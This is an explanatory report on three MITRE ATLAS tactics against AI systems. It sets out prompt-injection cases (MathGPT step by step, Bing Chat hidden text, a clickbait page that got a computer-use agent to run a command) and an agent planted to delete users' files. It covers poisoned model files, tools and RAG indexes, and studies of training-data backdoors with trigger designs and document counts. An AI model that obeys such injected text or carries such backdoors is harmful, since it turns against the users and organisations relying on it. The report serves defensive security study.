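# Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation in the MITRE ATLAS framework

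## What are the three tactics, and how do they differ from those in ATT&amp;CK?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of methods adversaries use against AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also maintains ATT&CK, an older and much larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", and security teams use its vocabulary to compare incidents and plan defences. ATLAS borrows ATT&CK's structure and much of its wording. Three ATLAS tactics cover what an attacker does after getting in: Execution (AML.TA0005), running something; Persistence (AML.TA0006), keeping access; and Privilege Escalation (AML.TA0012), gaining more permissions.

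The systems under attack range from malware detectors to products built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents from an index and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can use them in its answer. In an AI agent, the model also chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions such as email, search or a code interpreter. Retrieval and tools each give an attacker another place to plant text, and an agent's tools have permissions that the attacker may lack.

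### How the catalogue works

A tactic is the adversary's goal at one stage of an attack. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. For example, Poison Training Data is a technique for Persistence. A technique can belong to several tactics. AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker gets an agent to call its tools, appears under both Execution and Privilege Escalation because a single tool call can run a program and use access the attacker lacks.

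Attackers do not necessarily follow the tactics in the left-to-right order of MITRE's columns. Rees warns in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the older catalogue, that attackers skip columns, return to earlier ones and repeat them. For example, someone who poisons a public dataset may gain lasting influence over an AI model before its developer has trained it, and so before there is any system to enter.

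The evidence comes from case studies, which record an incident or a research exercise as a series of steps, each labeled with a tactic and a technique. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, includes a June 2025 exercise in which researchers from Cato Networks, a security company, attacked AI features in workplace software through Jira Service Management, a help-desk product. PromptRiskDB links the exercise to a technique called Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which it lists under both Initial Access and Persistence.

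Since September 2025 every technique has also had a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack on one's own defences) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The scale grades only the kind of evidence. A single incident is enough for Realized, however little harm it did, and the label doesn't measure how common a technique is. Some of the lower grades look odd for the same reason. In release 2026.07, MITRE rates searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target as only Feasible. Attackers have probably done this, but MITRE presumably has no case on file. PromptRiskDB lists the help-desk technique as Demonstrated as of May 2026,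 which fits an exercise with no known victim.

The entries have uses beyond classification. MITRE (2026) describes scripts from its Secure AI project for rehearsing prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots, and plans to build them into Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks.

### Where the three tactics came from

MITRE and Microsoft launched the framework in 2020, as Inside Cybersecurity reported. It was first called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and already had columns for Execution and Persistence. In the data file for release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) dates the current entries for both tactics to 24 January 2022, the same day as eight other tactics with ATT&CK counterparts. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics have a reference to an ATT&CK counterpart, and the exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, both from May 2021.

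MITRE added Privilege Escalation to ATLAS on 25 October 2023, together with Credential Access, at the time of its generative-AI update with Microsoft. Inside Cybersecurity mentions three case studies from that year behind the additions, including a leak of private data through a ChatGPT plugin. The tactic thus entered ATLAS as language models with tools were becoming a target.

MITRE next worked with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, to add agent-focused techniques to ATLAS. Zenity had already compiled an open-source matrix of attacks on agents. Version 5.0.0, in September 2025, had 15 tactics and 66 techniques. Version 5.1.0, in November, had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Version 5.4.0 added more techniques for agents in February 2026. ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, with numbers such as 2026.07, so any count needs to name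 its release.

### The definitions compared

In ATT&CK, an adversary pursuing Execution "is trying to run malicious code". ATLAS adds that the code is "embedded in AI artifacts or software". An AI artifact is a model file, dataset, configuration or other component used to build an AI system. The addition accounts for model files, some of which can run code when a program loads them. But "or software" covers all other software too, so the added phrase excludes almost nothing. The rest of the entry follows ATT&CK sentence by sentence. It even keeps the example of a script in PowerShell, a Windows command language, that looks for other machines on a network, which has nothing to do with AI.

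Both definitions of Execution require "adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system", which does not fit prompt injection well. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an adversary's instructions instead of those it was given, and it can be ordinary prose with no code. MITRE still lists it under Execution, which makes sense only if an instruction to a model counts as a kind of program.

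MITRE adapted Persistence more thoroughly. In both frameworks, the tactic means keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. ATT&CK's examples are hijacked programs and added start-up code, while ATLAS's are "poisoned training data or manipulated AI models". The new examples change the idea of keeping access. A poisoned model will survive a restart and a change of password, but the attacker may keep only an influence over the model's answers, with no way of logging in to anything, which the word "foothold" describes only loosely.

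ATLAS uses ATT&CK's text for Privilege Escalation without adaptation, and MITRE has not modified it since adding it. The examples of elevated access are system or root level, a local administrator, a user account with similar powers, and accounts with access to a specific system or "permission to perform a specific function". The last of these is broad enough to include an agent that is allowed to send email or query a customer database, but the definition gives no guidance on agents. The statement that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts would be useful here, but it appears in the entry for Lateral Movement, from October 2025.

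In ATLAS release 2026.07, Privilege Escalation and Persistence have no techniques in common, although the Privilege Escalation description borrowed from ATT&CK ends with the claim that the two often overlap. The claim is true of ATT&CK, where seven of the thirteen Privilege Escalation techniques in Rees's copy of the current matrix also appear under Persistence. The only overlap among the three ATLAS tactics is between Privilege Escalation and Execution, and it comes from agents' tools.

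### The techniques in release 2026.07

The table gives every technique under the three tactics, without sub-techniques. The last column shows where ATT&CK has a technique of the same name.

| Tactic | ATLAS technique | What happens | ATT&CK namesake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | AML.T0011 User Execution | A person opens or loads something harmful, such as a model file | T1204 |
| Execution | AML.T0050 Command and Scripting Interpreter | The attacker runs commands through a shell or scripting language | T1059 |
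| Execution | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | Text in a model's input redirects the model | None |
| Execution | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | The attacker gets an agent to call its tools | None |
| Execution | AML.T0100 AI Agent Clickbait | A web page lures a browsing agent into an action | None |
| Execution | AML.T0103 Deploy AI Agent | The attacker launches an agent in the victim's environment | None |
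| Persistence | AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model | The attacker alters the model itself | None |
| Persistence | AML.T0020 Poison Training Data | The attacker alters the data from which a model learns | None |
| Persistence | AML.T0061 LLM Prompt Self-Replication | An injected prompt makes the model repeat it in its output | None |
| Persistence | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | The attacker plants text in an index that a RAG system searches | None |
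| Persistence | AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | The attacker plants text in an agent's memory or conversation | None |
| Persistence | AML.T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | The attacker changes the settings that an agent loads | None |
| Persistence | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | The attacker submits text to a public service that an AI system later reads | None |
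| Persistence | AML.T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | The attacker plants text in data that a tool will fetch | None |
| Persistence | AML.T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | The attacker tampers with a tool that an agent uses | None |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.T0012 Valid Accounts | The attacker uses genuine credentials, often stolen | T1078 |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | As under Execution, but for the agent's permissions | None |
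| Privilege Escalation | AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak | The attacker gets a model to ignore its safety training or guardrails | None |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.T0105 Escape to Host | Code breaks out of a container onto the machine beneath | T1611 |

The three tactics contain eighteen techniques, one of which is listed under two tactics. Only four share a name with an ATT&CK technique, two in Execution, two in Privilege Escalation and none in Persistence. A tactic's definition is therefore a poor guide to its techniques. The definition of Privilege Escalation is copied whole from ATT&CK, yet two of the techniques under it make sense only for language models.

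The borrowed entries concern the accounts, shells and containers around a model, while the new ones mostly concern the model's inputs. ATLAS is still adding both kinds. Escape to Host has one of the highest ID numbers in the table, so it was added late, when most new entries were about agents. Agents often run code inside containers, which makes this old network technique relevant again.

The ATLAS Persistence tactic also omits some techniques that ATT&CK lists under Persistence. One is Valid Accounts, even though an attacker who logs in every week with a stolen password has persistence by any ordinary standard. Anyone who used the ATLAS Persistence column as a complete checklist for an AI product would miss the most common ways attackers stay inside the servers that run it. ATLAS is therefore useful as a supplement to ATT&CK but a poor replacement for it.

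### ATT&CK v20 and the division of labour

The three tactics also contain fewer techniques in ATLAS than in ATT&CK. ATT&CK v20, released on 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. In Rees's copy, 22 of the techniques fall under Execution, 22 under Persistence and 13 under Privilege Escalation. In ATLAS release 2026.07, the counts are six, nine and four.

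Version 20 of ATT&CK blurs the earlier division between the two catalogues, in which ATT&CK covered networks and ATLAS covered AI. MITRE's announcement mentions new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", and Rees marks two of them as new under Execution, Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698). In a direct injection the attacker types the instructions into the system, while in an indirect one they reach the model through a document, web page or message. Rees shows nothing new under Persistence or Privilege Escalation. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also mentions data theft through AI agents among the additions.

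ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS in one important area, since investigators can record a prompt injection in either framework. ATT&CK is based on observed attacks, whereas ATLAS also accepts laboratory results, so the new entries suggest that MITRE considers prompt injection an established practice among real intruders. But if the injected text then persists in an agent's memory or a RAG index, investigators still need ATLAS, because ATT&CK has no specific technique for this under Persistence.

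The two frameworks have also diverged in smaller ways. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month explain. ATLAS release 2026.07 still has a single Defense Evasion tactic.

In an "AI-enabled" attack, by contrast, the intruder uses AI as a tool, and the victim may have no AI system at all. The fullest study of these attacks in ATT&CK's terms comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious use and matched their activity to ATT&CK. It found uses of AI under all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, and counted 482 "unique sub-techniques". (Even v20 has only 479 sub-techniques, so the count presumably includes techniques that have no sub-techniques.) The share of actors rated as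 medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. The study included only accounts with enough detail to map, which may favour the busier attackers, so these figures are not rates for misuse in general.

None of this is evidence of how often anyone attacks AI systems. An intruder who asks a chatbot for a script that restarts malware whenever a computer boots is using AI to attack an ordinary computer, which is Persistence in ATT&CK's sense. Persistence in the ATLAS sense includes planting an instruction in the memory of a company's AI assistant, which the intruder may have written without AI. In some incidents, AI is both the attacker's instrument and part of the system under attack. Deploy AI Agent, in the table above, covers an attacker who launches an agent inside the victim's environment. The agent is the attacker's instrument even if the victim's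 systems supply the model, tools and permissions.

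## How do attackers get malicious code or instructions to run?

The Execution techniques in ATLAS range from an old method, User Execution (AML.T0011), to attacks that work only on language models. In User Execution, the attacker prepares something harmful and relies on someone else to open it. The harmful item is usually a program or an office document in ordinary malware, and often a model in attacks on AI systems.

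### Models that run code when they load

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, known as weights, which a developer has to save in a file before sharing them. Many Python developers have used pickle, the language's built-in format for saving objects. Pickle can save almost any object because its files contain instructions for rebuilding the object, and this is also what makes it dangerous. An attack works roughly like this:

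1. The user downloads a model and calls the function that loads it.
2. Python carries out the instructions in the file in order.
3. Some instructions import a function by name and call it with values from the file. Honest files need this to recreate complicated objects.
4. The attacker's file names a function that runs system commands, and Python calls it with the user's permissions.
5. Python rebuilds the rest of the model, which may then work normally.

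The malicious code has run before the model makes its first prediction, so checking the model's answers won't reveal it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) includes a 2025 case in which the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and accepts commands. Hugging Face scans uploads with Picklescan, which at the time could check a file only if the whole file loaded. These files were corrupted, apparently on purpose, so Python ran the malicious part and then failed on the rest, and Picklescan did not flag them.

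Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner, but MITRE warns that other malicious pickles may still get through. There were only two files, neither imitated a popular model, and the case study identifies no victims. But it does show that someone outside a laboratory had found a way past the scanner.

User Execution can also succeed when the user has done nothing careless. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, re-registered author names that their owners had deleted from Hugging Face and published models containing reverse shells under those names. Model catalogues in Google Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry still pointed to the names, so Unit 42 gained code execution on the cloud endpoints that served the new models.

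### Packages, links and tools

Malicious software packages work in much the same way. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, an unknown attacker exploited the way Python's installer chooses between packages with the same name. The attacker uploaded a copycat of a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, to the public package index. Linux users who installed PyTorch's pre-release version through the installer got the copycat instead, which collected password files, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory.

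Attackers can publish malicious packages under names that language models invent. Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security found that ChatGPT recommended packages that did not exist. The researchers published an empty package under one of the invented names and, by MITRE's account, tracked more than 30,000 downloads. Some downloads may have been automatic, so the figure is better evidence of exposure than of how many people were fooled.

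An attacker can use a malicious link to run commands through a victim's agent. In February 2026 the security company DepthFirst showed this with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. One click on the link could start a script in the browser, letting the attacker steal the token that controls OpenClaw and use it to run shell commands on the machine.

Poisoned tools require even less of the victim, who may only have to keep using an agent as before. The best-known case involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. An attacker posing as the email service Postmark registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public package registry. The first versions were legitimate, and the package passed 1,000 downloads a week. In September 2025 the attacker released a version that secretly sent them a copy of every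 email sent through the tool. This affected only users who upgraded and kept sending email, so we can't infer the number of victims from the download figure. The agent called the correct tool, and ordinary code inside that tool stole the email.

Other poisoned tools do depend on the model. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill, a package that adds abilities to an agent, for OpenClaw (then ClawdBot). Its text made the agent run a shell command and contact O'Reilly's server. Sixteen users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them.

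### The July 2026 change

MITRE used to define this whole family in terms of code. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, still uses the older wording. There, *User Execution* refers to unsafe code and malicious files, and *Unsafe AI Artifacts* describes the danger of saved models as "an opportunity for code execution".

On 31 July 2026 MITRE rewrote both entries. The definition of an unsafe artifact (AML.T0011.000) now includes artifacts that use an intended feature of the software rather than exploit a flaw. It also includes artifacts that run no code on the host and do harm only by changing the model's context, answers or actions.

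An exercise by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, which MITRE added on the same day, shows why the old wording was too narrow. The researchers used GGUF, a popular file format that packs a model's weights together with a chat template. The template combines the developer's instructions and the user's message into the text that the model receives. Without changing the weights, the researchers altered the template to add their own instructions whenever a chosen trigger appeared. The attack worked on eighteen models from seven families, and with four programs for running them. The altered files contained none of the dangerous function calls that scanners look for in pickle files.

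The new definition is more accurate, but it broadens the meaning of "user". Execution may now happen when someone sends an ordinary question to a model whose template an attacker altered months before. The definition also makes User Execution very similar to prompt injection, since the poisoned template causes harm by giving the model instructions.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection (AML.T0051) works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The developer's rules, the user's question and a retrieved web page all appear in the same input. Markers separate them, and developers train models to prioritize some parts over others, but this learned tendency can fail. Databases offer stronger protection because programmers can send a query and a customer's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Ordinary language models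 have no such separation, so a sentence in a web page can act as an instruction.

MITRE divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. In 2023 Kai Greshake of Saarland University demonstrated the indirect form against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read pages open in the user's browser. Greshake hid instructions on a web page in text with a font size of zero. The instructions made the chatbot talk like a pirate, coax the user into giving personal details, and offer a link that would send those details to the attacker.

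A triggered injection takes effect when an event starts the model. Zenity demonstrated this in June 2025 on a customer-service agent it had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. An incoming email started the agent, and instructions in the email made it reply to an address Zenity chose.

These forms overlap because "direct" and "indirect" describe how the text reaches the model, while "triggered" describes what starts the model. Zenity's email would also count as indirect, because it came through an inbox, but MITRE labels that step as triggered. Counts of injections by form are therefore likely to be partly arbitrary.

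### MathGPT, step by step

MathGPT was a public web application that answered mathematics questions with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic, so the application had it write Python code for each question and then ran the code. On 28 January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp turned this into an attack. MITRE divides it into nine steps:

| Step | What happened | Technique | Tactic |
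|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Stumpp studied typical injection prompts | AML.T0001 Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Reconnaissance |
| S01 | Stumpp used the application and suspected that it ran GPT-3's code | AML.T0047 AI-Enabled Product or Service | AI Model Access |
| S02 | Stumpp typed requests meant to override the application's instructions | AML.T0051.000 LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Execution |
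| S03 | A harmless request produced Python that printed a greeting | AML.T0042 Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging |
| S04 | The injection proved usable as a way in | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access |
| S05 | The application ran whatever Python Stumpp could get GPT-3 to write | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution |
| S06 | The code displayed the server's settings, including its secret GPT-3 key | AML.T0055 Unsecured Credentials | Credential Access |
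| S07 | Stumpp could have used the key to run up charges | AML.T0048.000 Financial Harm | Impact |
| S08 | Another request produced an endless loop that froze the application | AML.T0029 Denial of AI Service | Impact |

GPT-3 translated an English request into Python, and the application ran the code on a server that held the application's secrets. Running the code there seems a worse mistake than generating it. After Stumpp reported the problem, the developers filtered some prompts and replaced the key. These changes dealt with the known attack, but filtering prompts does not isolate the model's code from the server.

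Developers have repeatedly made the same mistake. Researchers at three universities found 20 vulnerabilities of this kind in 11 frameworks for building language-model applications, in work that MITRE dates to February 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described one in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. A search tool passed a value supplied by the model to a Python function that runs text as code, so an attacker could take over the host with a single injected prompt. Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability.

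### Shells, bait and hostile agents

Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) covers attackers who run commands through a shell such as PowerShell or a language such as Python. Almost nothing in the entry is specific to AI. The boundary between this technique and tool invocation is unclear. Step S05 of the MathGPT attack used a Python interpreter, but MITRE labels it as a tool call, so someone searching the case studies for AML.T0050 would miss it.

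AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) targets agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. In May 2025 the security blog Embrace the Red built a web page to trick Anthropic's Claude computer-use agent into running a command. The page had a button and instructions for visitors to confirm that they were computers. The agent clicked the button, which copied the command to its clipboard. The agent then opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The command only opened the calculator. Criminals already use this trick, called ClickFix, on people, and it needed little adaptation for an agent.

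With Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), the attacker launches an agent on the victim's system and gives it a goal. On 13 July 2025, someone added code to Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent with confirmation requests switched off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code on 17 July and had replaced that version by 25 July. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the code from working. MITRE rates the technique as Realized, possibly based on this failed attempt.

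### Does injected text count as execution?

The case for classifying prompt injection as Execution is that a model can act as an interpreter. A Python script is also only text until a program reads and acts on it. When a model has tools, a sentence in an email can delete a file just as a script can, and a defender will want both under the same tactic. MITRE recently decided to put prompt injection under Execution in ATT&CK as well, which suggests that this view now prevails there.

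But the tactic's definition requires adversary-controlled code, and the Bing Chat attack involved none, since even the link only carried the user's details to the attacker. MITRE also describes prompt injection as a possible initial access vector, although the technique is not listed under that tactic. A model may also ignore an injected command, whereas an interpreter runs a valid one every time. Check Point Research found this in June 2025 with a malware sample named Skynet, which contained text telling AI malware analysts to report that it was harmless, but the text did not work on the models Check Point tried.

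The case studies are no more consistent. MITRE labels the Bing Chat injection as Execution. It gives no Execution step to the PyTorch incident, where a malicious program ran on people's machines and stole their files. It also gives none to the incident where attackers ran cryptocurrency miners on hijacked Ray clusters (groups of computers used for AI work). In both records, MITRE lists the code's arrival under Initial Access and its effects under later tactics.

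On balance, classifying prompt injection as Execution is defensible when a system's output leads to an action, but weak when a chatbot only produces text. MathGPT's record is clearer on this than the definition of Execution, because it lists the injection and the running of Python code as separate Execution steps. This separation lets an analyst tell whether the model only followed the injected instructions or a machine also ran code.

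### Is indirect injection only a demonstration?

In release 2026.07, MITRE rates direct injection as Realized but indirect injection as only Demonstrated, meaning that no real attacker has used it in a recorded incident. The second rating looks too cautious, because MITRE records Skynet, a failed attempt at indirect injection, as an incident.

The security company Intrinsec describes a second case in its *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a review of 36 public cases. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that websites were hiding prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, meant to make the assistant remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

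Intrinsec lists this as one of two real incidents of indirect injection and lists none of direct injection, the reverse of what the ATLAS ratings would suggest. Its cases are a selection, so the counts are little evidence of frequency. The button is also a borderline example, because a third party writes the prompt, as in an indirect injection, but it arrives as if the user had typed it. Microsoft mapped the campaign to prompt injection in general and to neither form. Even so, companies were planting instructions in other people's assistants for commercial gain, which the rating "Demonstrated" describes poorly.

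### Defences

MITRE recommends scanning model files for unsafe calls (AML.M0016), using scanners that can handle files too damaged to load fully, a need shown by the Hugging Face case. Checksums (AML.M0014) and digital signatures (AML.M0013) can reveal that somebody has altered a file, but they offer little protection when the publisher is the attacker, as with postmark-mcp. Surprisingly, no mitigation in the release is devoted to safer file formats, even though formats that store only weights remove pickle's problem altogether. Safer formats would not have stopped the poisoned chat templates, which need separate inspection.

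Prompt injection is harder to stop. Guardrails (AML.M0020) screen the model's inputs and outputs, and input and output validation (AML.M0033) checks the data passing between an agent and its tools. MITRE advises doing this validation outside the agent, which makes sense because a model that is following an attacker's instructions can't reliably check its own output. In Semantic Kernel, a strict check on the search value could have blocked the attack regardless of the prompt.

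Another measure restricts tool calls once untrusted text has entered the model's context (AML.M0030). Google's Gemini had such a control in February 2024, but it applied only to the turn in which the untrusted text arrived, so Embrace the Red got around it with instructions that took effect only after the user's next message.

MITRE gives no failure rates for any of these measures, and even a low rate may be too high when an attacker can keep sending emails. Isolation (AML.M0032) is the safer choice for code because it does not depend on recognising the attack. If MathGPT had run its Python in a sandbox that held no secrets, Stumpp's requests would still have produced code, but there would have been no key for it to display.

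## How do attackers keep their hold on an AI system?

An attacker who gets something to run once usually wants the effect to last. Most of the nine Persistence techniques in ATLAS do this by altering data, whereas ordinary intruders leave a program or a login behind. Where that data is stored largely determines how long the change lasts and how a defender can remove it. The maturity ratings below come from ATLAS release 2026.07.

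| Where the change sits | Technique | Maturity | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model | Realized | Replacing the model with a clean copy |
| The model | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Realized | Retraining on clean data, or going back to an earlier model |
| What the model reads | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated | Deleting the document and everything indexed from it |
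| What the model reads | AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | Deleting the memory or abandoning the conversation |
| What the model reads | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated | Deleting the email, ticket or comment and any copies |
| What the model reads | AML.T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Feasible | Correcting the data source |
| The agent's setup | AML.T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Restoring the old settings |
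| The agent's setup | AML.T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Realized | Uninstalling the tool everywhere |
| The model's output | AML.T0061 LLM Prompt Self-Replication | Demonstrated | Finding and deleting every copy |

### Changes to the model

Manipulate AI Model has four sub-techniques. An attacker can poison the model's weights by editing them or by training the model further. An attacker can also change the architecture by adding or removing parts of the network. In 2021 researchers showed that they could insert a backdoor this way into models inside phone apps, and MITRE reports that they found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, some of them for face authentication. In the third sub-technique, the attacker embeds malware that runs when the model loads. MITRE added the fourth, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, in July 2026 to cover chat templates like those in the Pillar Security and Fujitsu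 exercise.

In Training Data Poisoning (named Poison Training Data in older versions of ATLAS), the attacker changes a model's weights through the developer's own training run, and may not need access to the developer's systems. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found enough domains for sale to poison ten popular datasets. After training, the attacker can take the poisoned pages down, and the model will keep the behaviour it learned from them.

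### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Training one in works roughly like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a rare string of characters, and a behaviour.
2. The attacker writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger, and gets them into the training data.
3. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text over and over, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. On the poisoned documents, the predictions improve if the weights link the trigger to the behaviour.
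4. The trigger hardly occurs anywhere else, so the other documents do little to weaken the link, and the model behaves normally on ordinary text.
5. After release, anyone who gets the trigger into the model's input sets off the behaviour.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, this would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The documents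 were meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

Planting the backdoor took more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The figure of 250 documents applies only to making a model produce gibberish, a behaviour Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without further training. Few attackers would have much use for it. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data, both for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German and for one that made a model comply with harmful requests. But the researchers did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the stage that turns a raw model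 into an assistant. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded.

### Does the backdoor survive further training?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that an attacker would want. When an agent working in a computer's terminal saw the trigger, it was meant to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion weights. Each model then went through clean post-training, in which it imitated good examples, learned from human preferences and practised terminal tasks for a reward.

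One of the triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's machines. With this trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Another trigger, a rare string planted in text the agent read, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even with the largest model.

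Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake note about a software change, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the rule produced only 3.2%. The prose documents are also harder to spot when filtering training data.

Still, 0.1% of this data was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string in a single training run, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts.

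*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that clean preference training deactivated. The attack planted it during fine-tuning by poisoning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Both experiments used preference data from the same Anthropic collection, which is largely about declining harmful requests. That subject is close to the behavior the fine-tuning backdoor interfered with, but has little to do with terminal commands. Clean training may therefore remove only the backdoors that concern what it teaches, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

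An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting poisoned comments on public web pages and followed them through the usual extraction and filtering. About 0.13% of attempts would get a comment into the training data. At this rate, getting 250 poisoned pages in would take a little under 200,000 attempts, which automated posting could manage. But the comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may well have less effect than 250 of those documents.

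Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. The trends may differ because a bias has no trigger, so ordinary training on conversations can weaken it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive during that training.

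### Text that the model reads

An attacker who can't access the model itself can use RAG Poisoning, which means planting a document where a retrieval system will index it and wording it to match a particular question. In August 2024 Zenity demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which indexes a user's incoming email. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier and instructions for Copilot to use that email as its only source. A user who later asked for the supplier's details before making a payment would get the attacker's account number with a convincing reference.

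AI Agent Context Poisoning targets an agent's memory or a single conversation. Many assistants save facts about the user and add them to later conversations, so one successful injection into memory can influence all of those conversations. Poisoning a single conversation normally affects only that conversation, but in a shared Slack channel, one person's message can change the agent's replies to everyone else.

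The other two techniques in this group overlap with RAG Poisoning and with each other. Prompt Infiltration describes the route, such as a public inbox or the help desk in the Cato Networks exercise, and Tool Data Poisoning describes the destination, which is any source that an agent's tool consults. MITRE accepts that one action may count as both, and a malicious help-desk ticket would also count as RAG Poisoning if the company indexed its tickets. There are therefore fewer distinct methods than techniques.

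### The agent's setup and output

An agent's configuration can include its standing instructions, its sources of knowledge, its tool settings, and the rule that a person must confirm risky actions. Researchers switched off that rule in OpenClaw. A change to the configuration affects every agent that loads the same file, including ones that start later. Of the nine techniques, changing the configuration is the closest to adding a start-up program on an ordinary computer.

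Since July 2026 MITRE has divided Tool Poisoning by whether the attacker alters the tool's description, code or responses. The postmark-mcp package had malicious code. A malicious description can affect an agent that never calls the poisoned tool, because the agent may load the descriptions of all its connected tools together, and one tool's description can then change how the agent uses another. Removing a poisoned tool from a public registry does not remove installed copies.

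Prompt Self-Replication needs no fixed storage, since any model that later reads the output may repeat the injected text again.

### Four cases

Tay, the only real incident of the four, was a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. In March 2016, users of the forum 4chan bombarded it with abuse, and it began to send similar messages to other people. The change outlasted the conversations that caused it, but Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours of its launch.

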